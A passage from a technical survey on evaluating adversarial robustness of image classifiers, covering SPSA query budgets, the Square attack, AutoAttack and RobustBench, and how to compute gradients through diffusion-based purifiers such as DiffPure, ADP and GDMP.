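On a linear loss with gradient g, the difference between the two queries is 2δ times g · v. For colour value k, a single direction therefore gives

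ĝ_k = g_k + Σ g_j v_j v_k, summed over all j other than k.

The first term is the correct gradient, and the sum is interference from the other 3,071 values. Each product v_j v_k is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the interference has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the sum of the squares of the other gradients. Averaging over n directions divides that variance by n.

If all gradient components have the same size, the ratio of signal to noise for each value is √(n/(D − 1)), or very nearly √(n/D). The interference is close to normally distributed, so the probability of getting a sign right is Φ(√(n/D)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For CIFAR-10:

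| Directions n | Queries per iteration | Signs right | Loss increase, as a share of the exact step's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 53% | 6% |
| 128 | 256 | 58% | 16% |
| 640 | 1,280 | 68% | 35% |
| 1,280 | 2,560 | 74% | 48% |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 79% | 59% |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 95% | 90% |

The last column is for a step that uses only the signs. Each wrong move cancels a right one, so if 58% of the moves are right and 42% are wrong, the net gain is 16%.

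The entries of a real gradient differ in size, so the ratio for value k becomes |g_k| · √n / ‖g‖₂, and the estimate is most reliable for the values that affect the loss most. Fewer signs are right overall than in the table, but most of the errors are on values that have little effect on the loss.

More iterations can only partly make up for a small n. If the attack takes sign steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, each colour value has nine possible positions, from −8/255 to +8/255 relative to the original. At every iteration, it moves towards the more damaging limit with probability p, the share of signs that are right, and away from it otherwise. The projection stops it at either end. In the long run, each position is p/(1 − p) times as likely as its neighbour on the less damaging side.

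With 128 directions, the average value settles only 48% of the way from its original brightness to the damaging limit, so the attack achieves only 48% of the possible increase in loss. With 8,192 directions, it achieves 99%. A tester using few directions can improve the result by shrinking the steps or averaging over iterations, but not by running more iterations of the same kind.

Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. When they held the total number of evaluations constant, attacks with larger batches of directions took longer to find their first adversarial examples but found them more reliably in the end. They also varied the batch size on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, while allowing up to 300 iterations each time. The target was an undefended ResNet-50 network with 75% clean accuracy, the budget was 2/255, and the sample was 100 images. They compared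 SPSA with natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws its directions from a Gaussian distribution, and zero-order optimisation (ZOO), which tests one colour value at a time. The second column applies the formula above to pictures of the usual 224 × 224 pixels:

| Batch size | Signs right, by the formula | Accuracy under SPSA | Under NES | Under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52% | 29% | 30% | 72% |
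| 512 | 52% | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 55% | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 59% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES performed almost equally well. ZOO was weaker, which is consistent with a simple calculation for a linear loss. ZOO's estimate for a single value is exact in that case, but 8,192 values are only about 5% of an ImageNet picture, so changing those alone gives about 5% of the loss increase from a full step. SPSA changes every value and gets 18% of that increase from the same number of queries, even though it gets the sign wrong for 41% of the values.

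With 256 directions, SPSA estimated the signs of the gradient barely better than chance, yet the network's accuracy fell by 46 points. Undefended networks are so fragile that a slight advantage, repeated over hundreds of iterations, is enough to break them. Settings that break an undefended network may therefore be far too weak to test a robust one.

Large batches take a lot of compute when the target is a purifier. At 8,192 directions, one iteration against a 100-step diffusion purifier takes about 1.6 million calls to the denoising network for a single image. This is presumably why tests of purifiers tend to use fewer directions.

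### What does "1,280 queries" mean?

Yoon and colleagues ran SPSA against their purifier, ADP, and gave the attack's strength as 1,280, which they call the "number of queries" in one passage and the "batch size" in another. These could be quite different quantities, because each direction takes two queries and a batch normally belongs to one iteration, whereas a number of queries may cover the whole attack.

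Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a number of iterations for SPSA. The default of 40 that they do give belongs to a different attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the purifier with a simpler function when it computes gradients. If SPSA also ran for 40 iterations, 1,280 has at least four possible meanings:

| What 1,280 counts | Directions per iteration | Signs right | Long-run loss increase, as a share of the maximum | Total queries per image |
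|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in each iteration | 1,280 | 74% | 87% | 102,400 |
| Queries in each iteration | 640 | 68% | 77% | 51,200 |
| Directions in the whole attack | 32 | 54% | 26% | 2,560 |
| Queries in the whole attack | 16 | 53% | 19% | 1,280 |

The percentages assume a linear loss with equal gradient components, a budget of 8/255, and the sign steps of 2/255 that Yoon and colleagues used. Forty iterations come close to the long-run figures. The first two readings seem more likely to me, because "batch size" usually refers to one iteration and the paper's formula sums over N directions at each update. But I can't tell from the paper's wording which reading is right, and the total number of queries differs 80-fold between the first row and the last.

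Even under the last reading, the attack would be a serious one against an undefended network. Uesato and colleagues needed only 2,048 evaluations per image to cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.5% to below 5%. The same number could easily be too small against a purifier.

The trial size is just as unclear. In the table that defines their attacks, Yoon and colleagues write SPSA's trial size as ε and fix ε at 0.5 for all experiments. But in the same table, ε is also the weight that two other attacks use to mix a pair of update directions, and 0.5 is a natural choice for an equal mixture. Elsewhere in the paper, ε is the perturbation budget. So the trial size may not have been 0.5.

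If it was, the attack was probably much weaker than it appears from the percentages. Each query would have shifted every colour value by half its full range, which is 16 times the budget and twice the standard deviation of the noise that ADP adds. The attacker would have been comparing losses on two very noisy images, and the difference would have been a poor guide to how small changes to the original affect the loss.

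Later work has repeated the figure without clarifying what it counts. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, tested their own diffusion purifier with "1,280 queries the same as in Yoon et al.", and they label the SPSA rows in their results table simply "1280". Despite the matching figure, the two defences faced the same attack only if both teams counted the same thing and used the same trial size, step rule and number of iterations.

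The published settings differ widely:

| Test | Directions n | Trial size δ | Step rule | Iterations | Queries per image, 2nT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, main tests | 8,192 | 0.01 | Adam, 0.01 | up to 100 | up to 1,638,400 |
| 2018, ImageNet comparison, smallest batch | 256 | not given separately | not given separately | up to 300 | up to 153,600 |
| 2019, adversarially trained network | 8,192 | not given | not given | 40 | up to 655,360 |
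| 2021, ADP | 1,280, 640 or fewer | perhaps 0.5 | sign, 2/255 | not given | unclear |

The query counts follow the published algorithm, in which the batch size n is the number of directions. If a program instead counts both points in each pair towards its batch size, the true query counts are half as large. "A batch of 8,192" could therefore mean either 8,192 directions or 4,096.

### What SPSA found in 2018

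Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on two defences that cleaned the image before classifying it. The first compressed each image with JPEG, which rounds the picture's data. Its proposers had tested it with transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for the undefended network and uses them on the defended one. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, the defence kept 15% accuracy under a transfer attack. Applying SPSA to the compression and the classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

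The second was PixelDefend, which searches for a similar image that a generative model assigns a higher probability, changing each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. Its developers had tried a gradient attack on the whole system, but the gradients vanished as they passed back through the search. The strongest attack they had used was FGSM transferred from the undefended network, and PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against it. SPSA cut this to about 10%, because it uses only the final scores and doesn't need gradients from the search.

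Uesato and colleagues were able to attack only 100 images, so the 10% result has a standard error of about 3 points. They also tested their own faster version of PixelDefend, which searches by gradient descent, while the original adjusts pixels one after another, and they accepted that exact values might differ. Neither limitation could plausibly explain a fall of 65 points. Unlike ADP and DiffPure, PixelDefend adds no random noise, so SPSA could compare two losses without chance differences between them.

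Attackers did not need SPSA to break a purifier with usable gradients. The high-level guided denoiser, which had won a competition for defences against attackers without access to the model, passes images through a single differentiable network. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% under a transfer attack and 0% under PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. *CAP-GAN* (Kang, Tran and colleagues, 2021), another paper on purification, says that attacks of this period gave purifiers a reputation for being more vulnerable than adversarial training.

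Uesato and colleagues called this kind of failure obscurity. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy, and any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Obscurity was at least 65 points for PixelDefend against the transferred FGSM attack and 15 points for JPEG compression against its transfer attack.

A defence is obscure only relative to a particular attack. PixelDefend was highly obscure to gradient and transfer attacks, and much less so to SPSA. Before running an attack, testers can often judge whether it would find adversarial examples if the defence had any. A transfer attack often would not, because an image that fools the bare classifier need not fool the classifier with a purifier in front of it. A defence can also be obscure because finding its adversarial examples takes a lot of computation. Uesato and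 colleagues suspected that an attack using more computation would have found still more adversarial examples for PixelDefend.

### When SPSA and PGD agree

SPSA is also a useful check on PGD. If SPSA breaks many images that PGD could not, PGD's gradients were probably misleading. Uesato and colleagues ran this check on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that they had no particular reason to suspect of gradient masking. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This was evidence against gradient masking, though they called it "far from conclusive".

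In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues repeated the check on a stronger network, which they had adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images. The network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA with a batch of 8,192 and 40 iterations, and 61.1% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts. The two attacks ended at similar losses on most images, and SPSA rarely did better.

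This agreement is good evidence that PGD's gradients were not badly wrong. By the formula above, SPSA with 8,192 directions gets about 95% of the signs right, so it should have exposed a large failure of PGD. With 16 directions, the same agreement would have been very weak evidence, because SPSA might have failed even if PGD's gradients had been useless.

The agreement does not show that either figure was close to the network's true robust accuracy. The same researchers ran MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that aims at each wrong label in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per label. Accuracy fell to 56.30%, nearly 5 points lower than under PGD and more than 8 points lower than under SPSA. PGD and SPSA had both used a loss that targets whichever wrong label currently scores highest, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. On some of the images that only MultiTargeted attacked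 successfully, PGD's final loss varied between restarts, which the researchers took as a sign of gradient masking on those images.

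## How does the Square attack work, and what does AutoAttack add to it?

The Square attack uses the same output scores as SPSA but doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes a random square patch of the image, queries the system once, and keeps the change only if the classifier comes closer to an error. SPSA needs 16,384 queries for a single step at the batch size Uesato and colleagues used in their main tests, which is more than the Square attack needs for three runs of 5,000 queries each. AutoAttack combines the Square attack with three gradient attacks, which tend to fail on different networks.

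### The ℓ∞ version

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, started from random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. Their attack tries to reduce the correct label's lead, which is its score minus the highest score among the wrong labels. (This is the margin loss with its sign reversed.) For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

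1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, each of the three colours moves by +ε or −ε at random. Query the result.
2. Take the current patch size from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for the patch.
3. For each colour, choose + or − at random and move every value in the patch to that limit of its budget.
4. Query the new image. If the lead has shrunk, keep the patch. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
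5. Repeat from step 2 until the system makes an error or the queries run out.

The patches start large and shrink, much as APGD's steps do, but on a timetable that ignores the attack's progress. The tester chooses only the share p of the image that the first patch covers. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack starts at p = 0.8, which gives these patches on a CIFAR-10 image:

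| Queries | Share of the image, p | Patch size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 80% | 29 × 29 |
| 10 to 50 | 40% | 20 × 20 |
| 50 to 200 | 20% | 14 × 14 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 10% | 10 × 10 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 5% | 7 × 7 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 2.5% | 5 × 5 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 1.25% | 4 × 4 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.6% | 3 × 3 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.3% | 2 × 2 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale the schedule of patch sizes for shorter runs. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein stop the attack after 5,000 queries without rescaling the schedule, so it never reaches the two smallest patch sizes.

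From the first query onwards, the Square attack changes every colour value by the full budget, up or down, unless that would take the value past black or full brightness. It therefore cannot fall short of the budget, as PGD does when it takes too few small steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full budget. The attack does not search smaller changes, such as 0.013 within a budget of 0.031.

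### Three iterations on a small image

Take a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels, none of them close to black or white. The correct label leads by 10. Suppose that raising a pixel by ε changes the lead by the amount in this table, and that lowering it by ε has the opposite effect:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
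| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker never sees these numbers, only the lead after each query. A possible run, with the patch sizes chosen for illustration, is:

| Query | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stripes | + − − + | + − − + | + − − + | + − − + | 7 | starting point |
| 1: 3 × 3 patch, top left, all + | + + + + | + + + + | + + + + | + − − + | 11 | discarded |
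| 2: 2 × 2 patch, top left, all − | − − − + | − − − + | + − − + | + − − + | 1 | kept |
| 3: 2 × 2 patch, bottom right, all − | − − − + | − − − + | + − − − | + − − − | −3 | wrong label |

The discarded patch flipped six pixels, and three of those flips would have helped. The attack lost them because it accepts or rejects a patch as a whole. Smaller patches can make such helpful flips later in the run, but each successful patch then brings a smaller improvement.

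The rule is also greedy, so if two patches would cause an error together but each increases the lead on its own, the attack discards both. Restarting from new stripes gives the attack another chance to find an error.

### The ℓ2 version

An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the change, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere. The attack begins by dividing the image into a 5 × 5 grid of tiles. It adds to each tile a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges, then scales the whole change to length ε.

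At each later step, the attack picks two random windows of equal size. It erases the change in the first window and moves that window's share of the budget to the second, where it mixes a new two-peaked pattern into the existing one. If the windows do not overlap and their changes in one colour have lengths 0.03 and 0.04, the change in the second window then has length √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The total length stays at ε, except for any part that the image's brightness limits cut off, which later steps can use again. As before, the attack keeps the new image only if the lead has shrunk.

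Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the peaks to imitate successful ℓ2 perturbations, which tend to concentrate on a few pixels.

### Why squares?

Convolutional networks first pass small filters over the image, and a patch has the most effect on a filter that lies wholly inside it. A 6 × 6 patch has room for a 3 × 3 filter in 16 positions. A 4 × 9 patch has the same area but room for only 14, and a 2 × 18 patch has room for none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, the shape closest to a square contains the most filter positions.

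They then tested the design on an undefended ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and using the same sign across the square within each colour channel reduced it to 73. Starting from stripes also helped. With a random start, the average rose to 91 queries and the median rose from 11 to 26.

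The Square attack's convergence proof gives a tester little assurance. It covers a variant with independent signs, on a smooth loss and without a perturbation budget, and it shows only that the search approaches a point where the gradient is small, which may not be an adversarial example.

### The original results

The attack's reputation began with its economy. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image against three undefended ImageNet networks. SignHunter, which tries to infer the signs of the gradient, was the closest competitor in average queries:

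| Network | Square: images unbroken | Square: average queries | SignHunter: images unbroken | SignHunter: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 1.0% | 471 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 0.1% | 129 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 0.3% | 95 |

On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone broke at least half of the images.

The average query counts cover only successful attacks, which can make the stronger method look worse. Under an ℓ2 budget of 5, Square averaged 1,100 queries against Inception v3, while an attack called SimBA averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square on only 7.1%, so Square's average included many harder images. On the images where Square, SimBA and a third attack all succeeded, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

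These networks were easy to attack with a budget of nearly 13/255. Adversarially trained networks take far more queries. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or a million queries for each image that survived every run. This lowered robust accuracy to 88.25%, slightly above the 88.13% reached by the best white-box attack of the time. On a second MNIST network, trained with TRADES, Square lowered robust accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier attack.

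### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack so that a tester would have nothing to tune. The standard version consists of:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Largest gap behind the best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 89.5 points |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 9, one per target label | 100 iterations | 11.9 points |
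| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target label | 100 iterations | 58.8 points |
| Square | 1 | 5,000 queries | 88.5 points |

The last column comes from Croce and Hein's results on 49 deterministic networks. For each attack, it gives the network on which that attack fell furthest behind the strongest of the four. (They put Square's largest gap at 70 points, but their additional results include a network that kept 88.55% accuracy under Square and 0.01% under targeted APGD.) A tester who relied on any one of these attacks except targeted APGD could have overestimated some network's robustness by more than 58 points.

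Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has a thousand labels, the attacks target only the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and it succeeds if that change fits within ε. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the correct label and the target as flat and uses the gradient to estimate where it lies. It then moves towards that boundary while staying close to the original image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the estimated distance is

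(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇(z_y − z_t)‖₂

where z_y and z_t are the logits of the correct label and the target. With a lead of 2 and a gradient of length 5, the boundary is about 0.4 away. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives 200/500, which is still 0.4. This may explain why FAB did so well on the Atzmon network, whose very large logits defeat cross-entropy: accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.73% under FAB.

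AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so combining attacks can lower the measured accuracy even when two of them are about equally strong. AutoAttack cut the Wang and Zhang network's accuracy to 29.35%, while targeted APGD alone left it at 33.61% and FAB alone at 31.19%. Croce and colleagues demonstrate the RobustBench software on 50 images with a shortened suite of attacks. The network labels 46 of the images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy makes it misclassify 19 of those, and APGD with the DLR loss then makes it misclassify one of the remaining 27. The robust accuracy is therefore 26 of 50, or 52%.

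### What the 2020 evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 networks from 35 papers. On 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from a 200-step PGD attack with 180 restarts. The published figures sometimes covered only part of the test set, so a difference of a point or two may partly reflect the choice of images, but this cannot explain losses of 30 points.

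Most of the adversarially trained networks lost only a few points of accuracy, and the collapses were mainly among defences based on newer ideas. Several defences with much higher reported accuracies than Mądry and colleagues' network turned out to be less robust than it.

### What Square contributes

Square adds almost nothing to AutoAttack on a well-behaved network. The CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues kept 66.63% accuracy under Square and 59.54% under targeted APGD. The whole suite lowered accuracy to 59.53%, so the other three attacks, including Square, together broke only one more image out of 10,000.

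Square is useful when gradients are unreliable. Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. The output can then jump as the image changes, and the gradient doesn't reflect these jumps. Clean accuracy was 79.28%. FAB did not lower this, targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34%, and Square reduced it to 20.44%.

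The standard suite showed that the defence was weak, but even the combined figure of 18.50% was far too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison. Its developers trained it against ℓ∞ changes, and its gradients are known to mislead PGD when the attack uses an ℓ2 budget instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square one run of 10,000 queries:

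| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 runs | Square, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

A hundred restarts helped PGD considerably but did not make up for the bad gradients.

Andriushchenko and colleagues state that gradient masking does not affect Square, which is true if the masking spoils only the gradient. Square still works only if its patches change the scores, because it discards any patch that leaves the lead exactly the same. Very flat or coarsely rounded scores can therefore obstruct Square too. Random noise causes a different problem by making a useless patch look helpful.

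### Randomised defences and warnings

Croce and Hein (2020) describe several versions of AutoAttack in the documentation of the released code. The "plus" version adds untargeted attacks, with five restarts each, to the standard suite. The "rand" version is for defences with random components and runs only two attacks: untargeted APGD on cross-entropy and on the DLR loss. Each attack takes 100 steps and averages the gradient over 20 runs of the defence at each step, so a full test of one image takes 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 forward and backward passes.

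The rand version leaves out FAB because FAB returns images right at the decision boundary, where a little noise is often enough to restore the correct label. It also leaves out Square, though Croce and Hein had used a modified Square in their tests of randomised defences. Their version ran for 1,000 iterations and accepted a patch only if it reduced the average lead over 20 queries.

Square had little effect in those tests. One defence kept 79.32% accuracy under Square but only 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy. Leaving Square out saves time but removes the only attack in the suite that doesn't need gradients, and randomised defences are among those whose gradients most need checking.

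In September 2021 Croce and Hein added automatic checks that warn the tester when the standard version may be unsuitable. The program checks for several conditions:

- The scores change when the same image goes in twice.
- The system returns probabilities where the attacks expect logits.
- The gradient is exactly zero.
- The defence runs an optimisation of its own at test time.
- Square breaks images that the gradient attacks missed.

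AutoAttack's warnings do not change the accuracy it reports, so a paper can report the number without the warning. DiffPure would trigger the randomness check in AutoAttack's standard version, but switching to the rand version does not show whether DiffPure's gradients are accurate.

Some researchers also use modified copies of AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a "Fixed AutoAttack" in its code. As of September 2025, the official repository had not been updated since May 2024 and contained no such change. Two papers' "AutoAttack" results for a diffusion purifier may therefore come from different programs, so each paper needs to name the version and the code used.

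### RobustBench and its rules

AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. RobustBench admits only defences whose gradients are not generally zero and which use no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time. Croce and colleagues doubt that other defences gain much real robustness, but they exempt from this criticism those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can certify the result. DiffPure and ADP are both random, so neither qualifies for the leaderboard in its normal form.

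For each network, the leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Another column marks networks for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit results from stronger attacks, especially for those networks.

The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 rose from 59.53% in Croce and Hein's original evaluation to 66.56% on the leaderboard in about 2022. A copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, reproduced in *Initial Query*, lists the top two networks at 71.07% and 70.69%. Both used 50 million additional synthetic images in training. Later entries may have overtaken them.

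### A fixed suite or a tailored attack?

The main advantage of AutoAttack is that everyone runs the same fixed suite of attacks, without having to choose settings for each defence. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines for evaluating defences could get it badly wrong, because each new defence required fresh choices of step size, loss and restarts. Developers also have little incentive to search hard for settings that would undermine their own results.

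AutoAttack has revealed some very large overestimates of robustness. In the results Croce and Hein published with the code, a defence by Jin and Rinard has a reported robust accuracy of 71.22% but only 1.35% under AutoAttack. Many of the later defences on the same list have reported figures within a tenth of a point of AutoAttack's, presumably because their developers had started using the suite themselves.

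This also means that developers can fit their defences to the test, even without intending to. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally robust versions of a network and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack result. AutoAttack will miss more adversarial examples on some versions than on others, and the developer will have picked the one on which it missed the most, so the published figure will be too high.

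A tailored attack, also called an adaptive attack, is designed to defeat a particular defence. It might replace a rounding step in the gradient calculation or use a loss that suits an unusual output layer. Athalye and colleagues broke defences with tailored attacks before AutoAttack existed. But tailoring takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the second may look stronger only because it was tested less.

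Croce and colleagues regard fixed suites and tailored attacks as complementary. They argue that a fixed suite is accurate enough for most defences that meet their three conditions, and that tailored attacks can correct the remaining errors. The evidence only partly supports this. On many adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's results closely match those of attacks that need much more computation, but Liu, Peng and Tang's automatically built combinations of attacks beat the best known results on most of the leading defences they tested. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

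*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the separate objection that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are so conspicuous that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which makes the leaderboard a poor guide to practical security. This objection is to the threat model, and it would apply equally to a tailored attack with the same budget.

The case for relying on the fixed suite is much weaker for purifiers. They fall outside the conditions under which Croce and colleagues defend it, and the rand version has no attack that could reveal bad gradients. Low accuracy under AutoAttack still refutes a purifier's claim to robustness, but high accuracy is weak evidence until the tester has also attacked the purifier with gradients computed accurately through all of its steps.

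## How should gradients be taken through a purifier?

A white-box attack on a purifier has to backpropagate through the classifier and then through every denoising step. Computing this gradient exactly takes so much memory that testers long used approximations. For DiffPure, the choice of gradient alone has changed measured robust accuracy by more than 27 points.

### Why a long purifier fills the memory

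Backpropagation has to store the results of every denoising step because the derivatives of most network layers depend on their inputs. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a 40 GB graphics card, while DiffPure takes 100. Du and colleagues attacked a purifier with 1,500 steps, but ordinary backpropagation on a 16 GB card could not get far beyond 150, even for a single CIFAR-10 image.

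### BPDA

Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences with no useful derivative. BPDA runs the true purifier on the forward pass and replaces it with a simpler function on the backward pass. A purified image looks much like the original, so attackers usually choose the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and the purifier adds nothing to the memory needed.

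BPDA also leaves out the purifier's effect on small changes to the image. Suppose an image has two pixels and the purifier replaces both with their average. At the purified image, the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. BPDA's gradient is (3, −1), so an ℓ∞ step raises the first pixel by α and lowers the second by α. This leaves their average, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The true gradient is (1, 1), and raising both pixels by α increases the loss by 2α.

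Real purifiers are far more complicated, but they too remove some patterns and keep others. BPDA can use its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA in Lee and Kim's test, 81.40% in *ADBM* and 80.39% in Du and colleagues' test. The similar results are not evidence of robustness, because all three tests used the same weak attack.

### The adjoint method

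The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for the original DiffPure results, treats purification as a continuous process. Its numerical solver works backwards from the purified image with the same random noise, so it does not need to store the intermediate results.

But the solver moves in finite steps, so the images it recovers on the backward pass differ slightly from those of the forward pass. It then computes the denoising network's derivatives at these slightly wrong images, and the errors can build up.

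Lee and Kim compared adjoint and exact gradients on a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. Nie and colleagues had also attacked a deterministic version with the adjoint method and measured 39.86%. The adjoint method can evidently work tolerably or very badly, depending on the solver and its settings.

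Inaccurate gradients can make a defence appear to improve robustness when it actually reduces it. SODEF adds a block governed by a differential equation to a classifier. Under AutoAttack, the classifier alone kept 53.69% accuracy. With SODEF added, accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but only 49.28% when it used exact gradients.

### A surrogate with fewer steps

A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or in many small ones. Lee and Kim therefore computed gradients through a shortened copy of the purifier, which they call a surrogate process, and used them to attack the full version. For DiffPure, the surrogate used 20 steps of 0.005 instead of 100 steps of 0.001.

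They also tested GDMP, a guided purifier that pulls each denoising step towards the input image to preserve its content. GDMP purifies each image four times in a row, with 36 denoising steps each time, while the surrogate took six. ADP needs at most eight steps, so they could use exact gradients for it.

Their PGD attack took 200 steps of 0.007, averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the defence, and had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and averaged the results over five repeats:

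| Defence | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% |
| GDMP | Surrogate, 24 of 144 steps | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% |
| ADP | Full | 33.48% |

The BPDA attacks ran for 100 steps instead of 200, so those comparisons are not exactly equal. But another 100 steps would hardly explain a 51-point gap when the attack was already levelling off.

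BPDA also concealed which version of GDMP was best. Lee and Kim tried it without guidance and with two measures of similarity to the input, mean squared error and structural similarity (SSIM):

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

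SSIM is by far the least robust of the three, but a developer who relied on BPDA would probably choose it, because it has the highest clean accuracy and seems under BPDA to lose almost no robustness. Guidance keeps the output close to the input, which presumably preserves some of the attack when the input is adversarial.

A less faithful surrogate can produce a stronger attack. Lee and Kim used six surrogates to attack their own defence, which purifies each image eight times. Robust accuracy ranged from 55.82% to 62.73%. The strongest surrogate used seven denoising steps and lowered accuracy slightly more than one with 20. They reported the lowest accuracy, which is the right choice when nobody can tell in advance which surrogate will work best.

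### Full gradients with checkpointing

Checkpointing saves memory by doing part of the calculation twice. Let u_K be the noisy image at the start of purification, and let each denoising step produce the next image:

u_{k−1} = D_k(u_k, z_k), for k = K, K − 1, …, 1

where z_k is the noise drawn for that step and u₀ is the purified image. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss with respect to u_k. By the chain rule,

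g_k = J_kᵀ · g_{k−1}, where J_k = ∂D_k(u_k, z_k)/∂u_k.

J_k is the table of derivatives of each output value with respect to each input value, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. DiffPure multiplies the attacker's image x by √α(t*) before adding noise, so the gradient for the attack is √α(t*) · g_K.

Each application of the rule needs only one saved image, its noise and the gradient from the step before. The attack can therefore proceed as follows:

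1. Run the purifier forward, saving every u_k and z_k but none of the network's internal results.
2. Run the classifier on u₀ and compute g₀ by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Load u₁ and z₁, run that denoising step again with its internal results in memory, and compute g₁. Then delete the internal results.
4. Do the same for u₂, u₃ and so on up to u_K.

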